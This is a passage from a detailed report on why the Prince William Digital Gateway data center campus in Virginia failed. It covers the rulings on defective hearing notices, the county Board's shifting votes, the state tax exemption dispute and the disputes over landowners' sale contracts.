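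The Court of Appeals ruled on that suit on 22 July 2025, about two weeks before Irving voided the rezonings, and found that the landowners had standing. Ten of the 11 lived next to the affected area or owned land less than 2,000 feet away, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors* (2025). They also cited modeling in which data centers raised the noise at their homes above 75 decibels, about the level 50 feet from a busy highway. That estimate was far above the limits the companies later promised, but the court was deciding only whether the landowners had alleged enough to sue.

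The landowners lost because the notice statute does not require supervisors to listen to the public. *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA*, in Potomac Local News, reports that the homeowners' association condemned the ruling for upholding what residents saw as deliberate disregard of public input. On 23 December 2025, the state Supreme Court refused to hear the landowners' appeal.

The two suits show that Virginia law requires a county to advertise a hearing exactly as prescribed and to have the ordinance ready for people to read, but not to prove that anyone on the Board paid attention to what speakers said. One practical reason for the difference is that a court can check a publication date far more easily than a supervisor's state of mind. The landowners' victory over the rezonings therefore gave them no right to a more receptive Board.

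### QTS's petition to the Supreme Court of Virginia

QTS filed its petition on 30 April 2026, less than three hours before the deadline. It called the ruling against the rezonings "unprecedented", according to Broadband Breakfast. Chap Petersen, the lawyer for the Burke plaintiffs, called Irving's decision "one of the most courageous legal decisions of our lifetime" in Boleman (2026), *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*.

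Both descriptions exaggerate how unusual the result was. In 2005 the Supreme Court enforced the same advertising statute in a case that involved more than 200 lawsuits over Loudoun County's revised zoning code. The Digital Gateway's size was new, but Virginia courts had never exempted large projects from the rules. QTS did have unsettled questions to raise with the justices. No higher court had decided whether the saving provision requires fault by the newspaper, or squarely resolved whether actual notice can excuse defective advertising.

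The American Battlefield Trust accused QTS of arguing, in the Trust's paraphrase, that the project's magnitude "should overawe both its opponents and the legal notice requirements". In their brief of 21 May, the Oak Valley plaintiffs made the more technical argument that, because the Board had not appealed, the justices could not help QTS "without also ordering the Board to implement the rezonings". They said any ruling would be an advisory opinion, which the court may not give. Bisnow's *Landowners Urge Virginia Top Court To Pass On Blackstone's Digital Gateway Fight* describes this as one of their main arguments.

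The Board's acceptance of a judgment declaring the rezoning ordinances void was a serious obstacle for QTS but perhaps not a decisive one. QTS was a defendant with its own appeal, and a valid rezoning does not need a second vote to take effect. If the justices had held that the ordinances had always been valid, QTS could have argued that nothing remained for the Board to implement except ordinary permits. But the justices never answered whether, if QTS alone had won, the county would have had to follow the judgment the Board had accepted or the new one.

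The petition made little progress. The Supreme Court chooses which appeals of this kind to hear. According to Kraft's *What's next for the Digital Gateway data center appeal*, a panel of three justices would first give QTS's lawyers 20 minutes, in late May or early June, to argue that the case deserved a hearing. The landowners' lawyers could file written objections but would not speak. There was no deadline for a decision, and Augusta Free Press, in *MAGA-connected data center developer wants to move forward with Northern Virginia project*, expected none before the fall.

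In early June, a judge paused a separate suit against QTS's developer until the Supreme Court resolved this case, according to Potomac Local News' *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused* (2026). When QTS withdrew on 2 July, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

### What remains undecided and how the law has changed

The withdrawal left the Court of Appeals' opinion in force. Because the court published it, Virginia's trial courts must follow it in later cases unless the Supreme Court or the legislature changes the law. Its greatest practical effect will probably be on how counties prepare ordinances. A county that used to finish the text along with the agenda now needs a complete draft, including the proffers, before its first newspaper notice appears.

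Several questions remain open:

- Whether an extra notice between the two required ones breaks a spacing rule.
- Whether a replacement notice four days after a newspaper's mistake appears soon enough for the saving provision.
- Whether "actual notice" requires a person to have really known about a hearing. The appeals court did not need to decide, because it held that actual notice could not excuse defective advertising.
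- Whether the rezonings were unlawful for reasons other than notice. Irving dismissed the Oak Valley plaintiffs' six other claims without deciding them. Hudson rejected the Burke plaintiffs' nine other claims, and the appeals court did not review that decision.

The legislature has meanwhile changed the timing rules twice. The table applies each version of state law to the notices that Prince William County ran on 2, 5 and 9 December 2023 for a hearing on 12 December. It leaves out the county's own rules and the missing text, and it combines the changes that Raphael and Williams Mullen describe.

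| State law | First notice | Gap between notices | Second notice | Would the county's dates have passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2023 | No separate limit | At least 6 days | 5 to 21 days before the hearing | No |
| 2023 | No more than 14 days before | At least 6 days | No separate limit | Yes, if 9 December counts as the second notice |
| 2024 | No more than 28 days before | At least 6 days | At least 7 days before | No |
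| 2025 | No more than 28 days before | None | At least 5 days before | Yes, with 2 and 5 December |

In November 2024 the Board amended its ordinance to follow whatever state law requires, rather than trying to keep its own version up to date. This removed the problem created by the old five-day rule.

The 2025 law also guarantees the public less time than the rules that defeated the Digital Gateway. Because it sets no minimum gap between notices, a county could apparently publish them six and five days before a hearing and make the ordinance available with the first notice. Residents would then have six days to read it, one day more than they had in December 2023.

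## Why the county and the companies gave up

The county could have fixed the defective notice by advertising and voting again. It had almost eleven months to do so between August 2025, when Judge Irving voided the rezonings, and July 2026, when QTS quit. The Board instead kept defending the old vote, at a total cost of $1.72 million, and then dropped the defense. The companies left one after the other.

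The rulings made a new Board vote necessary, which required both a Board majority in favor of the campus and companies that still wanted to build it. The elections best explain why the Board never held that vote. Virginia's dispute over its tax break for data centers, slow power supply and the appeal of other sites may have affected how long each company kept trying, but the evidence that they did is weaker.

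### Appealing instead of applying again

Much of the press blamed the notices alone. Bloomberg Law's headline was *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026). In *Brookfield affiliate abandons Virginia data center over administrative snafu*, Walter-Warner wrote that botched newspaper notices "were enough to bring down" Compass's plans. Walter-Warner attributed the failure to the companies, although the county was responsible for advertising the hearing.

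The courts invalidated the rezonings, which the opponents' election victory had not done. Deshundra Jefferson, a critic of data centers, became chair of the Board in January 2024, but the rezonings stayed in force for another 19 months. Virginia law makes it hard for a county to take back a valid rezoning once the owner has spent heavily in reliance on it. If the 2023 approvals had been valid, QTS and Compass might have been able to build despite a hostile Board.

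Prince William's supervisors could have approved the project again after losing in court. Fairfax County's supervisors did this with their zoning code, which they still wanted after a court voided it.

The companies had good reasons to prefer an appeal. A win would have restored the 2023 approvals on their original terms, including the 60-foot height limit beside the battlefield park. A new hearing would have reopened everything, including the height and noise limits, before a Board with more critics of data centers than the one that had approved the project. An appeal was also the only route that did not depend on the supervisors' votes.

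### How the majority disappeared

Support for large data center campuses on the eight-member Board shrank from one major vote to the next:

| Vote | For the data centers | Against | Abstained or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, plan amendment | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| December 2023, rezonings | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2026, ending the legal defense | None | Unanimous | |
| July 2026, plan amendment for Dulles South, another large campus | None | Unanimous | |

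In the 2022 vote, five Democrats were in favor and two Republicans were against, according to Potomac Local News' *Supervisors approve Prince William Digital Gateway comp plan amendment*. The eighth member, Republican Pete Candland, lived in the corridor and did not attend.

Candland had joined neighbors in agreeing to sell their land for the campus. This conflict of interest required him to recuse himself from votes on the project, as Fox 5 DC's *Prince William Co. board votes in favor of land use charter* reported. He also faced a recall petition and lawsuits over the project, and he announced his resignation in December 2022, the month after the vote. The petition and lawsuits were accusations, and Fox 5 DC reported no finding that he had acted improperly. Recusal is the usual way to handle such a conflict, but it left the people he represented, including those on Pageland Lane, without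 a voting representative on the largest land-use case in the county's history.

Robert Weir took over Candland's seat and led the attempts to postpone and then deny the rezonings. The controversy over Candland's land therefore hurt the project, because Candland had not been voting and Weir voted against it.

The Democrats' support weakened too. Kenny Boddye voted for the plan amendment but abstained on the rezonings. Ann Wheeler lost the 2023 Democratic primary to Jefferson, who, according to Quartz, campaigned against unchecked data center growth. Because Wheeler lost in a primary, a change of party doesn't explain her defeat.

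If Jefferson had been chair instead of Wheeler in December 2023 and the other supervisors had voted the same way, the rezonings would have lost by four votes to three.

The preservation lawyer Betsy Merritt is probably right that the new Board would have refused the project, even though not all of the project's supporters had gone. Victor Angry, who had moved to approve all three rezonings, was still a supervisor in April 2026. Merritt therefore overstated the change when she said, as quoted by All Virginia News, that voters had removed the project's supporters.

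Mac Haddow, president of the Oak Valley Homeowners Association, made a different accusation, about the Board's lawyers. In InsideNoVa's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023*, Haddow said that the obvious solution in 2023 was to "just readvertise the hearing", and that the county attorney "appears to have followed the data center operators" in going ahead. The county attorney, Michelle Robl, had warned the Board of a likely legal challenge in her memo, which partly counters this accusation. The memo suggests that the supervisors went ahead knowing the risk, and it does not support the idea that the companies were directing her.

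### Why the new Board kept defending the old vote

Jefferson's record as chair complicates the political explanation, because a Board determined to stop the campus could have quit defending the rezonings much earlier. Instead, the county kept paying lawyers to defend them for more than two years after she took office, and it appealed when Irving ruled against it.

The supervisors decided to withdraw in a closed session, and InsideNoVa's report of the vote gives no official reason for the decision or the long wait. The wait has a few plausible explanations. A new chair has only one vote, and at least one member of the old majority was still on the board. A county may also want to defend its procedures whatever it thinks of the project, since a bad precedent could endanger its other approvals. And leaving earlier would not have ended the lawsuits, because QTS and Compass were also defendants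 and could have continued without the county.

On 14 April 2026, two weeks after the Court of Appeals ruled unanimously against it, the county voted unanimously to withdraw from the appeals. Continuing would have meant asking the state Supreme Court to reinstate approvals that the chair had never wanted. Angry said the county might still respond to any court orders.

The homeowners' association was grateful that the county would no longer spend taxpayers' money "to fight against its own citizens". The money probably mattered more as a political embarrassment than as a cost. The finished campus was once forecast to bring in $400 million a year, and the $1.72 million in legal spending was less than two days of that revenue, so a Board that still wanted the campus would not have given it up to save on legal costs.

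On 7 July 2026, five days after QTS quit, the Board unanimously refused to amend the county's plan for Dulles South, a data center proposal of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The vote is the clearest evidence of how a new request would have fared. U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam praised the decision in a statement that day, saying that the project would have been one of the largest in the world and that residents feared its energy costs and water use.

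Unlike Dulles South, the Digital Gateway already had the change it needed to the county's plan, which would have helped QTS and Compass. However, it was next to a national battlefield park and had faced organized opposition for longer. The Dulles South vote came too late to affect QTS's decision, but a company that had dealt with the supervisors for five years could probably have predicted it.

### The state tax exemption

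While the appeals were under way, Virginia's legislators were arguing over a tax break that makes the state attractive to data centers. Virginia does not charge sales tax on a data center's computers and other equipment if the project brings at least $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs. In economically distressed areas, the thresholds are $70 million and 10 jobs. Operators still pay the county's annual tax on the same computers.

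The sales tax exemption saves a buyer of $400 million of computers $24 million at Northern Virginia's usual rate of 6 percent. That is slightly more than the $21.6 million the county would collect on those computers over five years at its current rate. Filling the Digital Gateway's 22.2 million square feet once would have taken about $39 billion of equipment, and the exemption would have saved the buyers roughly $2.3 billion. Many of those buyers would have been tenants, so the exemption mattered to QTS and Compass partly because it helped them attract customers.

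The exemption cost the state $1.6 billion in the most recent fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). Potomac Local News estimated the cost at nearly $2 billion a year.

In February 2026 the state Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, eight years early. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs its finance committee, led the effort. Senate Democrats argued that the tax break mainly benefited large companies, including QTS, while raising costs for other electricity customers. The House of Delegates, also controlled by Democrats, wanted to extend the exemption with new restrictions, and Governor Abigail Spanberger sided with the House. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, they argued that early repeal would amount to breaking a contract and might damage the state's business climate.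 The two chambers' budgets were more than $1 billion apart, and the regular session ended without an agreement.

A special session settled the matter in late June. Under the compromise described in Cardinal News' *General Assembly passes a budget consumption tax for data centers included* (2026), data centers kept the exemption but must pay a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. The state can keep up to $600 million a year and must refund the rest to the companies in proportion to what they paid. The budget also requires state regulators to write noise standards for data centers and collect data on their use of energy, water and generators. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) notes that the exemption runs through 2035, while the electricity tax is temporary.

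Neither side liked the deal. Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called Virginia "no longer a reliable partner". Brennan Gilmore of Clean Virginia, which lobbies for renewable energy, thought the deal favored the industry, because a capped two-year tax would not come close to making up for the exemption.

### Whether taxes drove the companies out

There is moderate evidence that taxes influenced Compass's decision. Quartz cites Bloomberg's report that the disagreement over incentives was a factor. Walter-Warner wrote that Compass cited public opposition and lawmakers' hesitancy over tax breaks. Both articles draw on Bloomberg, so they count as one source. On the day Compass left, CoStar News' *Brookfield unit drops out of giant data center development project in Virginia* (2026) also linked the decision to taxes.

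The timing of Compass's exit is consistent with doubt about the tax exemption playing a part. Compass left on 29 April, when nobody knew whether the exemption would last beyond 2027, and all the equipment for its campus would have arrived after that year. Compass's statement doesn't mention taxes, but the phrase "compounding regulatory hurdles" is vague enough to include them.

QTS's timing, however, suggests that the threat of repeal was not its main worry. It filed its appeal on 30 April, in the middle of the stalemate, and withdrew it on 2 July, after the exemption had been saved. The budget had become final only three days earlier, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Celebrates Record Education, Healthcare, & Housing Investments in Final Budget* (2026). A company worried mainly about repeal should have been more willing to continue in July than in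 April.

QTS may still have disliked the settlement, but its greater worry was probably what the legislature would do next. Lucas still wanted to end the exemption early, and a campus with a 20-year build-out would have been buying equipment long after 2035. The new electricity tax costs about $96 million a year, before any refund, for every gigawatt used around the clock, so a campus averaging 2.4 gigawatts would have owed about $230 million a year. But the tax was due to last two years, and no building on Pageland Lane could have been running in time for QTS to pay much of it.

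State taxes also apply in every county. They could be a reason to leave Virginia, but QTS said it would stay in the state, and they are a poor reason to leave Pageland Lane for somewhere else in Virginia. They can't explain why the supervisors didn't vote again either. The county sets and collects its own data center taxes and had been raising the rates for years, so it still had much to gain from the campus.

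### Power supply and other sites

Lifton (2026) argues in *Doomed from the start* that the campus failed because the companies chose a bad site. According to Lifton, the county had too little transmission capacity, too many data centers and well-organized opponents before the campus was proposed, so refusal was inevitable. Lifton works for GatherGov, a firm that sells developers information about local government meetings, so the argument that developers should have watched those meetings more closely also promotes the firm's product.

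Route Fifty's *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?* (2026) describes transmission capacity tightening in Loudoun and Prince William counties and projects taking longer. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told Northern Virginia Magazine that power availability and local opposition were moving investment inland, toward Texas and the Midwest.

Lifton's evidence is unreliable. The article gives Jefferson the wrong surname and dates her victory to 2024. It also reports a backlog of 25 to 30 years at PJM, the regional grid operator, and presents it as a waiting list for data centers. PJM's queue is for power plants waiting to connect to the grid, while data centers connect through the local utility. A shortage of new power plants can still delay data centers, but a developer cannot use the figure to estimate how long it would wait for electricity.

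Lifton raises an economic point that the campus's supporters had left out. Virginia gives less school funding to counties it rates as wealthier, and data centers make a county look wealthier. Part of the tax revenue from a new campus would therefore have replaced state money. Lifton gives no figure for the loss, so the point does not justify the article's conclusion that data centers had the opposite of their promised effect on revenue. It may still have made the supervisors less eager for the campus.

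"Inevitable" is also hard to reconcile with what happened. The Board approved the campus in 2023, when the shortage of power lines was already well known. Dominion was still trying to move ahead with two substations for the campus in late 2025, and QTS thought the site worth a Supreme Court appeal in April 2026. Slow power supply would have made the approvals less valuable, since a data center earns nothing until it has electricity, but it did not stop anyone from seeking them.

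The evidence that QTS had alternatives is stronger. On 13 July, 11 days after it withdrew, QTS (2026) announced a campus in Hall County, Texas, with the developer Lancium, and expected it to bring more than $10 billion of investment. An agreement of that size takes months to negotiate, so QTS was almost certainly working on it while its Virginia appeal was pending. That doesn't necessarily mean QTS withdrew because of Texas, since a company that large can build in several states at once. But having good sites elsewhere made it easier for QTS to abandon the difficult one in Virginia.

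QTS may also have dropped plans for a separate campus in Prince William County, but this is unconfirmed. The claim comes from SentiSense's *Blackstone's QTS Abandons Several Data Center Projects*, an automated summary for investors that does not give the campus's name or location. Potomac Local News, which covers the county closely, mentioned only the Digital Gateway when it reported the withdrawal. The claim is too weak to show that QTS was leaving the county altogether.

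### Why Compass left first

Compass gave up on 29 April and QTS appealed the next day, although both companies faced the same ruling, Board and tax dispute and had almost equal shares of the campus.

Compass Datacenters' *Statement Regarding Digital Gateway Project* (2026) quotes its president, AJ Byers, who blamed the courts and government in general: "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles have effectively closed a viable path forward". Two weeks later the company's chief executive, Chris Crosby, was more direct at an industry conference covered by Bisnow's *Compass Datacenters CEO On Walking Away From 12M SF Project*. He called the ground for the ruling a "technicality" but said the process had shown that the county did not want the campus. He said Compass would walk away from the $40 million it had spent and the community would lose $15 billion of investment, but "that's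 OK, they don't want it".

Crosby's remarks are the best evidence from either company about why there was no second vote. He had good reason to blame a clerk's mistake, which would have made his company look unlucky, but he said it was unwelcome. He was also presenting a defeat favorably and telling other counties that investment goes where people want it. The $40 million Compass had already spent was less than 0.3 percent of the planned $15 billion, and small compared with what it would have had to commit next.

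QTS's appeal does not show that it disagreed with Crosby about the county. Filing a petition costs little compared with a campus worth tens of billions of dollars, and missing the deadline would have ended the case for good. Filing let QTS decide later whether to continue. QTS was also in a dispute with some of the landowners over their sale contracts, which gave it another reason not to concede that the project was over.

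David Duncan, the president of the American Battlefield Trust, said at the time that QTS was "clearly fighting a losing battle". Its chances were poor. The justices accept few such appeals, and the homeowners argued in May that the court could order nothing useful without the Board. Even if QTS had won completely, it would have been building half a campus in a county whose government had turned against it, without Compass to share the cost of roads and power lines.

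No new court ruling against the rezonings came in the nine weeks between QTS's petition and its withdrawal, so either something else changed or QTS finished a review it had not had time for in April. w.media concluded that the company, now alone, no longer thought the effort worthwhile, and CRE Daily's *QTS Walks Away From Virginia's Digital Gateway* stressed how long the opposition had lasted. Both readings are reasonable, but QTS has never published its reasons. Poor odds in court and the lack of any support from the county fit its behavior in both April and July. The tax dispute fits only if QTS was waiting for its outcome.

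### If the advertising had been in order

Suppose that the county had run the notices on time and had the ordinances ready for people to read.

The opponents would still have had 15 other claims, six that no court has decided and nine that only Judge Hudson has rejected. Their complaints about the missing building locations, the loosely worded proffers and the changes made during the hearing suggest some arguments they could have made.

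It is hard to say how strong such claims were. Hudson threw out the nine without a trial, which suggests they were weak, but he had also thrown out the notice claim that later succeeded. The companies would at least have been in a much better position. Their approvals would have been presumed valid, and opponents would have had to persuade a court that the Board's decision was unlawful for a reason less clear-cut than the date of a newspaper notice. Jefferson's Board could not easily have revoked the approvals. Lenders and tenants might have hesitated during appeals, and power would still have arrived slowly, but QTS and Compass would probably have kept going.

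### If the old majority had survived

Wheeler's majority would probably have voted again if it had been in office when Irving ruled in August 2025. It had approved the project in 2023 against the advice of the planning staff and the Planning Commission, and after a warning from its own lawyer. A new hearing would have cost far less than an appeal and taken weeks instead of months. Supporters might have welcomed the chance to answer the charge that they had rushed.

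They would have needed Boddye to abstain again, though, as he had when the rezonings passed. A second hearing would have given opponents another chance to win him over. The county's case for the campus was also weaker by then, because data centers elsewhere in Prince William were on course to bring in more than the $400 million a year once forecast for Pageland Lane.

A vote in the summer of 2026 would have been even more doubtful. By then the Board had voted unanimously to stop defending the rezonings, and its members included Angry, who had argued for the campus in 2022.

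## What happened to the land, the sellers and the county's plan

When QTS withdrew its appeal, the land along Pageland Lane kept its agricultural zoning, but the county's long-range plan still designates the corridor for data centers. Most owners who signed contracts with QTS appear never to have completed a sale, and some have sued to get out of their contracts.

### What a new applicant would need

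A company that wanted to revive the project could skip the first of the two steps that QTS and Compass had to take, which was getting the county's comprehensive plan amended. The Board took more than 15 months to adopt that amendment, and the courts left it in place, as All Virginia News noted in November 2026. There is no public sign that the Board has begun to repeal or replace it.

The amendment would let an applicant argue that data centers fit the county's plan for the land. Planning staff accepted that argument in 2023 but still recommended denial, and the Board can refuse a rezoning that fits the plan. The applicant would also need the owners' consent, new drawings and proffers, a hearing before the Planning Commission, a properly advertised Board hearing and a Board vote. Because the site is outside the county's data center district, the applicant would normally need a special use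 permit too.

Developers inside the district could previously build data centers by right, meaning without asking the Board to approve each project. Potomac Local News' *Prince William Supervisors Eye Data Center Overlay End* (2026) described a proposal in June to end this. The Board voted unanimously on 22 September to end the automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). The change does not affect the Pageland Lane owners, who never had that right, but it shows how the current supervisors would probably treat a request from them.

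In July the supervisors refused Dulles South, a campus with much the same setting as the Digital Gateway and the same argument about power lines. WTOP News put the campus, planned along Sanders Lane, at 43 million square feet, nearly twice the floor area approved for the Digital Gateway. Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William County residents look to sell land outside Gainesville* places Sanders Lane directly north of Pageland Lane, across Sudley Road, and describes it as similar, mostly rural country with a transmission line alongside. Owners there had also hoped to sell to data center developers.

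The Board may have little reason to repeal the amendment quickly. It can block any project on Pageland Lane by refusing to rezone the land, while repeal would require another advertised hearing and probably anger the owners. Repeal would also remove the amendment's guidance on parks, open space and building heights near the battlefield. Leaving the amendment in place mainly helps a future applicant who faces a friendlier Board. The next regular election for supervisors is in November 2027.

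Prince William County is still revising other parts of its plan nearby, and lists amendments under way for Sudley Road as far as Pageland Lane and for the Manassas Battlefield Bypass, a proposed road around the park. These amendments could affect traffic through the corridor but would not change its designation for data centers.

### How one owner assembled the site

Mary Ann Ghadban, a real estate broker who owned 55 acres on Pageland Lane, became interested in selling to data center companies in 2019. A single property was too small and had the wrong zoning, so she recruited neighbors to offer their land together. According to Judge Leonie Brinkema (2023) in *GW Acquisition Co. v. Pageland Liab. Co*, a federal ruling on one of the resulting disputes, the group had four owners with about 529 acres in August 2020, and more owners then signed listing agreements with Ghadban, bringing the total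 to about 801 acres in 27 parcels. The first application to change the county's plan covered this land.

Ghadban owned part of the land, was the broker for the other owners and would earn a commission on the sale. The listing agreement disclosed this and included a request that the owners waive any conflict of interest. It also required Ghadban to try to value each owner's land equally, because the project needed every owner to take part.

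Ghadban divided the land for sale into two groups about two miles apart and asked more per acre for the group that included her own property. She said the cheaper land was farther from water and sewer lines and would cost more to develop. Some owners in the cheaper group suspected that she was raising her own price at their expense.

After the Board widened the study area in 2021, many more owners joined. The Washington Times (2022) reported that more than 100 had agreed to sell for a combined $2.1 billion. InsideNoVa later reported nearly 100 residents, but the two outlets may count couples, companies and family trusts differently.

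### The price per acre

Bristow Beat's *Pageland Lane Residents' Property Taxes Plummet Following Rezoning* reports that QTS and Compass agreed to pay about $1 million an acre, which is the best available figure. Dividing the $2.1 billion total by the 2,139 acres in the planning area gives almost the same amount, but this is weak confirmation because someone may have calculated the total by multiplying the acreage by $1 million. The exact prices in Brinkema's opinion are redacted, but the two price groups show that $1 million can only be an average or a round figure for QTS's land.

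One million dollars an acre was an excellent price for farmland, but it was less than half what data center land in the county was selling for by the 2025 tax year. Some of that land probably had zoning or power that Pageland Lane lacked, so the prices are not directly comparable. Still, an owner who had agreed to about $1 million an acre could reasonably think QTS was getting a bargain.

### What the sellers gave up while they waited

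QTS's contracts made each sale depend on the county's approvals becoming "final and unappealable", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William landowners sue county over increased tax due to Digital Gateway*. QTS therefore did not have to pay after the Board's vote in December 2023 while lawsuits over the approvals continued, and those lawsuits ended with no approvals in place.

Such conditions are common in land deals because developers don't want to own land they can't use. The condition works much like an option for the buyer, who gets the land at the agreed price if the rezoning succeeds, even if the market has risen. If the rezoning fails, the owner keeps the land but has lost years in which they might have sold it to someone else. An owner who expects to move also has little reason to replace a roof or plan the next decade of farming.

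The owners also had to help with the rezoning. In *GW Acquisition Co., LLC v. Pageland Limited Liability Company*, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson (2025) quoted a contract that required the seller "to actively and fully support and cooperate with" QTS's affiliate, including by signing applications and approving proffers promptly.

A court enforced this duty against Jon Brower, who managed a family company with about 132 acres. Brower had not signed papers that QTS's affiliate needed for its application, and in 2022 the affiliate sued and obtained an order compelling him to sign them. The Browers then sought $4.6 million from Ghadban, alleging fraud and breach of her duties as their broker, according to the Prince William Times (2022). They said she had served her own interests and failed to tell them about better offers, including one from Chuck Kuhn, a rival buyer.

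The evidence was against the Browers. In a recorded meeting, Ghadban had told Brower to get out of the deal if he was unhappy with it, and Brower had replied that this was "fair enough". Brinkema called the dispute a case of "sellers' remorse" and ruled for QTS's affiliate and Ghadban on the main claims. The federal appeals court affirmed the decision in June 2025. Less than two months later, Judge Irving voided the rezonings that the Browers' sale depended on.

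### The contract deadline behind the December 2023 vote

The sellers' contracts also help explain why QTS wanted the Board to vote before the end of 2023. If the Planning Commission and the Board could not approve the rezonings before 30 December, the contracts of all the landowners in the project could be terminated, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Sellers must comply with P&S agreements* (2023).

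This deadline came up in court because the Browers' company and another family, the Mitchells, were refusing to approve the proffers. According to the Prince William Times (2023), they argued that they could already leave their contracts because QTS had missed an earlier rezoning date in them. On 6 October, four weeks after QTS's affiliate sued, Brinkema rejected their reading and ordered them to cooperate. Virginia Rocket Docket Blog's *EDVA Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction Requiring Property Seller to Execute Rezoning Proffer* (2023) notes that they were the only two holdouts and that the project could not proceed without their land.

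A properly advertised hearing a week or so later would still have met the contract deadline, but a postponement into January would have missed it and let every seller leave or ask for more money just as a new Board took office. The deadline therefore explains QTS's hurry better than the one-year limit on the Board's time to act, which Raphael dismissed. It doesn't show that the supervisors acted for the same reason.

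The voiding of the rezonings may also have reopened the question of whether the contracts' deadline of 30 December 2023 was met. The Board voted in time, on 13 December. But because the rezonings were void from the start, sellers can argue that QTS had no rezoning on 30 December and that they became free to leave the contracts. QTS could answer that the contracts called for a vote by that date and allowed years of litigation before the approvals became "final and unappealable". The answer depends on the full wording of the contracts and any later extensions.

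### Taxes on a sale that had not happened

Some owners faced much larger tax assessments while they waited. Data Center Dynamics reported that the assessed value of one 76.5-acre parcel rose from $1.62 million in 2023 to more than $25 million in 2024. At the county's fiscal 2027 tax rate, the yearly bill on those values would be about $14,000 and $216,000. Twenty owners sued the county, arguing that it was taxing them as if they had already sold.

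Bristow Beat reported the opposite, that owners would pay less in 2024 than before. It relied on figures from Bill Wright, a Gainesville activist who opposed the campus, and criticized the county for not assessing the land at its contract price. Potomac Local News' *Complaints spark 2nd review of PW Digital Gateway area property values* (2024) helps reconcile the reports by showing that the assessor had cut the land value from $1.5 million an acre to $329,000 and valued houses the companies planned to demolish at $100.

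The 76.5-acre parcel was valued at about $327,000 an acre, so its huge increase came even at the reduced value. The assessor's formula could have saved owners from a far larger bill while big farms' owners still paid many times what they had before. Bristow Beat's claim can't be true of this parcel, though it may be true of others.

Farmers can also lose a tax break when their land is rezoned. Under Prince William County's *Use Value Assessments Program*, the county taxes qualifying farmland on its value as a farm rather than its market price. Owners who rezone to a more intensive use can owe rollback taxes, which recover some of what they saved in earlier years. Because the court's ruling means the 2023 rezonings never legally happened, anyone who paid rollback taxes because of them can argue for a refund. The ruling also helps owners who said their 2024 assessments were too high, although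 even farmland may be worth more when the county's plan favors data centers.

### Ghadban's suit against QTS

Ghadban was on QTS's side in the Brower case, but by April 2026 she was leading a group of owners who wanted out of their own contracts with the company. According to Quartz, their suit in federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia alleges that QTS broke its obligations by completing its purchase from one family but not from the other sellers. If this is right, QTS owns at least some land on Pageland Lane even though it abandoned the campus.

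QTS's affiliate responded with its own suit, claiming that the owners were improperly trying to back out of binding contracts. The Brower rulings support QTS on one point, by showing that courts will hold a Pageland Lane seller to a contract the seller regrets. But Brower was refusing to help with a rezoning that QTS was still pursuing, whereas Ghadban had championed the project and her group objects to what QTS did after the vote.

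The federal judge stayed the owners' suit in June 2026, which made sense because a win for QTS in the state Supreme Court could have revived the approvals and therefore the sales. The judge also ordered both sides to file a joint report on the state case by 30 October 2026, according to Potomac Local News.

QTS's withdrawal on 2 July removed the reason for the stay. Published reports do not make clear whether the parties have since settled or resumed the case. QTS's position is now harder to defend, because it would be holding owners to contracts for a project it says it is terminating. The "orderly termination" it promised could include releasing them, but its published statement did not mention the contracts. A release would let the owners look for other buyers, though none could now offer a data center price without taking on the same zoning risk. Compensation for the lost years would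 be worth more to the owners, but they would have to show that QTS broke the contracts, which explicitly placed the risk of a failed rezoning on both sides.

### Farms, a preserved battlefield or another sale

Neighbors have the zoning they wanted. Chris Wall, one of the Oak Valley plaintiffs, told NBC Washington that his family had moved there 20 years earlier for the peace and quiet. At the time, the county restricted development in the area as part of its Rural Crescent. But a later Board changed the plan and voted to rezone the land, and another Board could do so again.

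Preservationists want protection that lasts longer. In the American Battlefield Trust's *It is Time for the County To Drop Out of This Lawsuit*, the group's president, David Duncan, objected to "intense and inappropriate industrial development" next to the park. He later told Northern Virginia Magazine that part of the site was core battlefield, where soldiers fought. A preservation group would naturally start with that part. It could buy the land or pay for a conservation easement, under which the owner keeps the land but permanently gives up the right to develop it. An easement binds later owners whatever the Board decides about zoning.

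Either route needs willing owners and would be very expensive if they still expect data center prices. At $1 million an acre, the 1,760 acres that the Board rezoned would cost $1.76 billion. At about $21,000 an acre, the 2023 assessment of the 76.5-acre parcel, they would cost $37 million. That total is probably too low, because the assessment may have included the tax break for farmland and land near Washington is valuable for houses. Still, the price of conservation depends heavily on whether owners believe data centers might come, and the surviving plan amendment gives them some reason to believe so.

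Owners who still hope to sell to a data center company can wait for a different Board. Others can sell to homebuyers or farmers at much lower prices, or stay. All Virginia News's account of the site in late November mentions no conservation purchase, easement or new application. Until QTS releases its sellers or a court rules on their contracts, anyone else who buys their land risks being drawn into a lawsuit.

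## What the outcome shows about local limits on AI data centers

One reading of the Digital Gateway's defeat is that residents can now stop even the best-funded projects. Blackstone and Brookfield backed the two developers, and the county had approved the campus, but the neighbors won. Broadband Breakfast wrote that the companies' exit "may have marked an inflection point" for Northern Virginia. Another reading is that the case was unusual, involving a site beside a national battlefield park, a one-vote majority and a clerk's unanswered email, and that companies will build the same capacity somewhere else. Chap Petersen, the Burke plaintiffs' lawyer, called the victory "essentially a miracle", which fits the second reading, though he probably didn't intend it that way.

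The national evidence supports the first reading on politics and the second on computing capacity. Opponents now often stop data centers, usually without the help of a defective notice. But the Digital Gateway was a small part of what companies plan to build in the United States, and its construction had not begun.

### The "world's largest" campus

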